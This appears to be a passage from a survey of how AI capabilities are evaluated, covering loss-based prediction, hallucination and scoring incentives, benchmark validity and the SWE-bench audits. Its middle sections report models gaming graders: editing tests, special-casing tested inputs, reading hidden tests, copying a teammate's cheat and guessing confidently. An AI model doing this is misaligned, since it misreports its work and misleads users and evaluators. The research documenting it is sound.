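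Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss per token hard to compare. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the total bits by the number of characters. If the three tokens in the earlier example had 12 characters in total, their 6 bits would equal 0.5 bits per character. The researchers used recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them.

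The correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The fit is close for models from many different developers, but the models also ranged widely in size, and larger models tend to be better at both prediction and benchmarks. Scores predicted from the fitted line were typically off by about 3 percentage points, which could easily reverse the order of two competing models.

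The correlation between test scores and compression also depends on the kind of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code, so an evaluator still has to decide which text resembles the work.

Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and a separate check suggested that they had trained on material from two of the benchmarks, including some test questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out when they calculated the mathematics correlation, which is defensible but makes the fit look better. Checking a suspicious benchmark score against a model's compression of fresh text takes little effort, because the text is easy to collect and about 3 million characters were enough for a stable result in general knowledge.

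Loss is an average, so it is a poor way to find a specific failure. Text in a shift-12 cipher is so rare that a model could be unable to decode any of it and still have almost the same loss.

Word counts can also be compared with benchmark scores directly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models of the same size on different public collections and calculated how predictable a benchmark's words were from each collection's word frequencies alone. These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with 3.36-billion-parameter models:

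| Training text | Bits per word of the benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.65% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.20% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.77% |

The collections rank in the expected order, but the larger difference in bits comes with the smaller difference in accuracy. DCLM and C4 differ by 0.1 bits but more than nine points of accuracy, while FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ by 0.35 bits but only about three points. The collections also differ in quality, so vocabulary probably explains only part of the result.

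Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no post-training. Post-training teaches a model to predict good responses to requests, and the model may get worse at predicting ordinary web pages as its answers improve, so its loss on those pages would be a poor guide to its ability. They did not measure how much post-training weakens the relationship between loss and ability. They cite Yuan and colleagues (2023) for early evidence that a base model's loss is still related to its mathematics scores after further training, though only for Llama models.

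## Tests derived from post-training and its graders

The experiments so far mostly tested for weaknesses caused by next-token prediction. Post-training has different objectives, so it should cause different weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program, and it rarely checks everything a user cares about.

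An evaluator who knows how the grader works can look for answers that the grader would accept but a user would reject. Suppose a program grades code by running it on five inputs. Code that solves the problem gets full marks, but so does code that gives the right output for only those five inputs. If the problem is hard and the shortcut is easy, the model will get full marks more often by taking the shortcut, so training will make the shortcut more likely. The evaluator would therefore predict that the model will sometimes pass tests without doing the task.

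The same reasoning predicts confident guessing. If a grader gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

### Why pre-training already produces false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident false statements, often called hallucinations, to both phases of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

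Their analysis of pre-training compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half false. We can use a language model to judge each one by counting it as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Let err be the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv the share of the collection that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that:

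err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In a well-calibrated model, for example, statements it assigns a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. Pre-training tends to keep δ small.

Suppose some people's birthdays never appear in the training text. The model can't distinguish each right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it spreads its probability evenly. No date then has a high enough probability to count as valid, so the model misclassifies all the true statements, which are half the collection, and err_iiv is 0.5. With |V|/|E| at 1/364 and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 99.7%, the same as for picking a date at random.

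The analysis also links errors to how often facts appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species has probably not seen them all. GPT-4's poor results on obscure birthdays fit this pattern. According to the theory, a base model will also tend to give a false date when it could have said that it didn't know.

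The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, and it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the earlier paper, also discusses a failure that counting mentions would not predict. Models often invent references to books and articles, although people usually mention a publication many times. The paper suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

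### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and k the number of points lost for a wrong one. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so a guess has an expected score of:

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores one point and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is 30% confident should guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, because its expected score is 0.3 points. With a one-point penalty, the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" is better. In general, guessing is better only if the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than k/(k + 1), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold is zero without a penalty, 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points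 and 90% for nine.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes from real software projects. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that because developers choose data, training methods and models partly by these scores, the scores encourage guessing even if no one intended it.

Accuracy alone can hide how often a model gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

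Kalai and colleagues ran four larger models on the same questions. The next table gives each model's accuracy and score with a one-point penalty. The other two columns are calculated from those scores, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
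| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last on accuracy but second with the penalty. When it did answer, it was right about 55% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5 at 53%. The models ran on default settings, and Kalai and colleagues warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison.

The experiment tested whether measuring accuracy would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. In the fix it tried, the model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed about two thirds of the errors.

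Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. With a one-point penalty, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models guessed less when the penalty was stated. They still guessed too much, because with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

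Users rarely state a penalty, so an evaluator also needs to know what a system does without one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It applies a four-point penalty afterwards, without telling the products, so it measures how readily they decline to answer by default.

### Does the reward cause the guessing?

Frequent guessing in a finished model fits the prediction, but pre-training alone could also cause it. A better test is to change the reward and see whether the guessing changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave some credit for "I don't know." A moderate amount of credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that the reward can control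 guessing, though it doesn't show what rewards the developers of GPT-5 or Grok 4 used.

A wrong answer can also have causes other than guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a common misconception, or give a valid answer that is missing from the answer key. Asking the same question several times can help identify guesses. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave look like guesses, whereas a misconception would probably produce the same wrong answer each time.

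### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested the other prediction, that models will satisfy a grader without doing the task, in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the unit tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, the "one-off" version requires 5, and the "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. A correct solution fails both versions, so a model that passes either one must have taken a shortcut.

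Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. Eight models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained puzzles, so testing it on puzzles alone would have wrongly suggested that it rarely cheats.

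An ordinary score does not show this. The same models passed an average of 83% of the original SWE-bench tasks when they could see the tests, and cheated on an average of 38% of the conflicting tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

ImpossibleBench measures what a model tends to do, so it isn't a capability evaluation. It matters for capability evaluations because a model that takes shortcuts on impossible tasks may also take them on possible ones, where every shortcut counts as a success. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of this when they used another model to flag suspicious passes on the original tasks. They read some of the flagged attempts and judged that most of those were cheating. But cheating fell almost to zero when they hid the tests from the model, as the standard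 version of SWE-bench does, so the problem mainly affects evaluations where the model can see or reach the grader.

Some of the items have faults that Zhong and colleagues did not intend. They discarded changed tests that either the official solution or an empty one could pass, which removed 8.8% of the one-off SWE-bench items and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out another 54 one-off and 66 conflicting items, out of 348 each, because the changed test file was broken (for example, some no longer compiled). Repairing a broken file is different from editing a test to get a pass, so the published rates are approximate. Still, faults in about one item in six could not account for a rate of 76%.

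### Changing the instructions

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the LiveCodeBench tasks. When told to implement the specification, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified, GPT-5 cheated on over 85% of the conflicting tasks. With the strict instructions it cheated on 1%, while o3 still cheated on 33%. None of the wordings significantly changed performance on the original problems, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

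Wording made less difference on SWE-bench, where the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A cheating rate therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model.

Later experiments show the same sensitivity in newer models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The second group also had instructions for working in a team, so the comparison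 does not perfectly isolate the sentence's effect.

A reward-based analysis would predict this, because the sentence describes the grader. But the model may also have taken the sentence as permission, which is the explanation Vaid favors. Seeing other models' work had an even larger effect. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the models that saw it cheated too, so testing one model alone would have missed most of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's successful cheat.

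### Are impossible tasks too artificial?

People rarely ask for code that must pass contradictory tests, and a model may behave differently when an honest solution exists. But faulty tests do occur, and even SWE-bench has some that reject correct solutions. A programmer would want to know whether a model reports such a test or works around it.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids the objection by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Most of the seven models cheated more than half the time, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule in the prompt about what counts as a valid solution reduced cheating by only 6.21 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule. Judges had to decide which solutions counted as cheating, so these rates depend more on interpretation than ImpossibleBench's, which need only a pass or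 a fail. *CheatBench* (2026) tests for cheating in mathematical research, professional work and visual tasks, and also finds that current models often cheat.

Together, these results make it unlikely that models take shortcuts only on impossible tasks. The cause is less clear, because people often write online about code that passes its tests, and models may have learned some of this behavior from that text in pre-training. To find out how much comes from reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it, ideally with different graders.

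Outsiders usually can't do this because developers disclose little about their rewards, though OpenAI did trace "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 to a reward for superficial use of web tools. An evaluator can still guess the likely graders, since code comes with tests and mathematics problems come with answers. Those guesses are enough to suggest what to test, but an evaluator could not have predicted from them that gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 would behave so differently.

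Reasoning about rewards can also lead to wrong predictions about details. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy, perhaps because a shortcut in a complicated project also takes some understanding of the code. Reasoning about rewards would suggest more cheating on harder tasks, where honest work is less likely to succeed.

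### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has shown how much cheating can affect a capability measure. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, though it might finish them much faster.

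In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

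| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model appears to succeed on nearly all of them, the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest task, so the estimate is an extrapolation. This helps explain how the test could produce a figure of 270 hours.

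Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. It also relies on the assumption that the remaining attempts are representative, but a model may well cheat more on some kinds of task than others.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual method and the most sensible of the three for a user who needs the work done within the rules. It can still understate ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. The higher cheating rates on easy SWE-bench tasks suggest that this may happen. Undetected cheating would overstate ability. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating in attempts at impossible SWE-bench tasks, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it, so even the lowest of the three estimates depends on how good the detection is.

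METR also notes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to assess GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

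## Reviews and statistics of standard benchmarks

When cheating made METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, METR used the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend instead. There is a good case for using standard benchmarks this way. Everyone uses the same items, so we can compare a new model with its rivals and with models from several years ago. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. If a general ability explains this, a combined score should help us predict performance on tasks that no benchmark includes.

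Training-derived tests rarely allow such comparisons, because researchers usually run them on a few models and don't repeat them when new ones appear. But standard benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, which happens when the leading models score so close together that the differences mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Most old models would score near zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate the newest ones, so tracking progress over several years requires linking several benchmarks.

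### How a factor model combines scores

A factor model explains a large table of scores with a few hidden numbers. Suppose students who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry and history. We could give each student one number for ability and each exam one number for difficulty, then choose the numbers that best reproduce the marks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for language models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

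score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% and 88%. If the difficulty were 0, both models would score over 99%, and we could not tell from the benchmark which was better.

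The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can work with so many gaps because the benchmarks overlap in the models tested on them. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but both share benchmarks with models released between them.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of commonsense puzzles, to zero. Epoch's public index uses a different scale, which assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

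A common scale lets researchers answer questions that they couldn't answer with any single benchmark. For example, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models grew by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. The acceleration is less certain than these figures suggest, because their detection method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

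### Does the index predict anything outside its benchmarks?

The formula reproduces most of the benchmark scores fairly well, but Ho and colleagues chose its numbers to do exactly that. They also checked it against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models for which they had both figures, and used the rest to test it:

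time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

If the result is in minutes, this gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Individual benchmarks usually did worse. Eighteen of the 38 had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average, even though METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming.

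This is direct evidence that a combined score has predictive validity, but Ho and colleagues had time horizons for only about 26 models, so the test used roughly ten. Newer models also tend to have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated. The evidence would be more convincing if the index predicted which of several models released in the same month had the longest time horizon. METR's time horizon is also a test result, and it may not predict performance at work.

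*Messier* (2026) provides some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on Epoch's particular choice of benchmarks. It used existing results from agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. Its model gives each AI model one ability, θ, and each task one difficulty, β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

The resulting ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's, though the two collections contain different benchmarks. The agreement is less impressive if many of the models were released years apart, since almost any reasonable measure would rank a 2026 model above one from 2023.

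### What a single number leaves out

A single capability score can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch, in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability. The second, which he called "Claudiness," measured a pattern common in Claude models, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A company choosing a model to read diagrams would therefore learn more from image benchmarks than from the overall score.

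The index also depends on how researchers divide the questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without changing any questions or answers. MMLU's extra law questions cause the same problem. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work.

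Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asks whether the common factor is an ability at all and compares three ways of estimating abilities from scores. A plain average treats every score as accurate, so a model that memorized one benchmark's answers gets credit for them. An ordinary factor model allows for some error in each score, which helps when one result is out of line with the others, but it ignores the size of the language models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the main factor mostly reflects size. Psychologists don't have this problem, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

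Computer scientists developed another approach, which starts from the relationship between size and performance. But it treats all variation in scores as real, including errors, so it fits the known benchmarks too closely and does worse on new ones.

Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model," in which an AI system's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some error in each score. If one of two systems with the same number of parameters does better than expected for its size on several logic tasks, that is evidence of an ability in logic. A large system might beat a small one on the same tasks only because of its size.

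Kearns fitted all three models to results from a public leaderboard of open AI models. The structured model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model after accounting for complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the computer scientists' approach. The structured model is a useful improvement on a plain average, but the tasks it predicted came from the same collection, BIG-Bench Hard, as those used to fit it. These tasks may resemble each other more than they resemble anything a user would ask for.

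### Rankings after the same preparation

Benchmarks agree less about models than the case for a combined score suggests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 open models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of models and calculates:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

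The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Benchmarks for the same skill were not much more consistent. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had had more practice than others at certain kinds of question. To make the preparation equal, they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set, and then tested the models on separate questions. This required 1,464 trained models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

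The average τ rose to 0.76, so two benchmarks now ranked 88% of the pairs in the same order on average. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose to 0.84. The average τ for NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions whose rankings had differed most from the others, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar change when they looked for common factors. One factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% afterwards, or 93% for Qwen models alone. The factor also increased with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

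The training also strengthened the correlation between benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, raising the average τ from 0.48 to 0.74. Perplexity before the extra training predicted scores after it well for base models (τ = 0.78), but less well for models already post-trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). Huang and colleagues tested only base models, so they did not measure this effect of post-training.

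These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how much practice models have had on each one. But agreement was easier to achieve because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any reasonable test should rank the largest above the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. They could not include leading commercial models, which are much larger and which outsiders often can't train.

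The choice of test also depends on which capability we want to measure. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning what it can do after suitable training, from its performance as delivered. Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort referral letters. If it plans to train the model on thousands of its own letters, potential is the right thing to compare, and these results suggest that almost any good benchmark would give a similar ranking. If it will use the model as it comes, earlier training matters too, because a model that has had more training on medical letters will do the job better, even if a rival could have learned to do it just as well.

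The choice of test therefore matters more for delivered performance than for potential. The hospital also needs to know whether the practice that raised a model's score will help with its letters, since practice at multiple-choice medical questions might raise a benchmark score without helping the model much with sorting. Zhang and colleagues point out that no benchmark matches an application perfectly, and that even benchmarks for the same skill give conflicting results when models are tested as delivered. This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark's label, and it makes testing on the hospital's own letters more attractive.

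### Rating what each question demands

Even a reliable average doesn't show which questions a model will get right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by rating individual questions. They call the resulting collection ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

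They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. In a classic puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds, because the answer depends on what she believes, and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

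The other two scales rate things that can distort a score. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorized a common one. Volume is how much work the question takes. A question that gives credit only if ten easy sums are all right is harder than a single sum, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how hard the answer is to guess, because a question is easier when it comes with multiple-choice options.

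A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, because rating them by hand would take a great deal of expert time. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same scales to choose smaller test sets, says the rater was GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with people's and found good agreement. The questions came from 63 tasks in existing benchmarks, and 15 language models answered them.

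Zhou and colleagues use the decline in a model's success as each demand rises to calculate its ability level on every scale. In their example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. An average of the four abilities would not show this.

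To make more accurate forecasts, they trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. It predicted better than programs that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in its training. This is stronger evidence of predictive validity than a correlation between averages, because the predictions are about individual questions of an unfamiliar kind. However, those questions came from benchmarks, not from people's work.

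The ratings also showed that many benchmarks included demands their designers had not intended, or lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, claims about whether AI can reason contradict each other because they came from tests that required very different levels of reasoning.

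ADeLe can predict only the failures that its scales describe, and most of the scales come from research on human abilities. Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 12 should get the same rating for logical reasoning as decoding one that shifts them by 13. The Atypicality scale might capture some of the difference if the rater knew which shift is more common. But no scale rates output probability, which had a large effect on GPT-4's accuracy. The method allows evaluators to add such a scale, though the idea for it would have to come from an analysis of how models learn.

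### How researchers build benchmarks

The mismatch between what benchmarks claim to measure and what they require may arise partly because researchers seldom define the ability being measured. To check how often they define it, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keywords reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, from which people chose the final 445.

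Each paper had one main reviewer from a team of 29 experts, who answered a fixed set of questions about the ability, the task, the scoring and the claims. Here are some of the results:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
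| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |

Most papers defined the ability, but Bean and colleagues judged that almost half of the definitions were contested. For example, people disagree about what it means for a model to be harmless. So only about 41% of all the papers had a definition that experts would widely accept.

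About 55% of the papers deliberately selected at least some items to cover a defined range of tasks, which is a systematic alternative to random selection. But 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used such data for some of their items. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The low figure for statistics matters in practice. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other, and both take a 500-question test. Their scores will differ by three percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. A reader who saw only the scores might easily conclude that one model was better.

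The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also gave every paper equal weight, so an obscure benchmark counted as much as a famous one, and it left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Poor practice may be less common among the benchmarks that people use to compare models, although those can have serious faults too.

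Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K as an example and judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, despite probable contamination. But they object to treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. They suggest rating its problems as Zhou and colleagues do, to see how much each one depends on reading comprehension and how much on logic.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified shows that much can go wrong with a benchmark even when its makers take care. The original SWE-bench uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. Companies widely used this "Verified" set when announcing new models.

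The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

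The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation," which the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. In another, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests checked all of them, but the description covered only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the best model's 80.9%. The slow progress may therefore have been due more to the test's limits than to the models'.

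Contamination had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that a later version of the software had added this setting, so its training data apparently contained information about the developers' actual change. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain over the previous six months.

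OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem to see what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini gave the description and the exact fix for one problem after receiving only its identification number.

Strict tests lowered models' scores while memorized solutions raised them, so nobody can say whether a score of 80% was too low or too high without knowing the size of each effect. Apart from the slowdown, the scores showed little sign of these faults. OpenAI found them by having people read the problems and by questioning the models about the problems.

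OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as more difficult than the Verified set and notes that it covers four programming languages instead of one. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

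OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review looked at tasks that the filter did not flag, so there may be more broken tasks.

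*SWE-Bench Pro* also had the opposite fault: some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks were broken in other ways, mostly by overly strict tests or by missing or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75%, but the best score was 80.3%, so some models must have passed tasks that OpenAI considered broken, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original fix.

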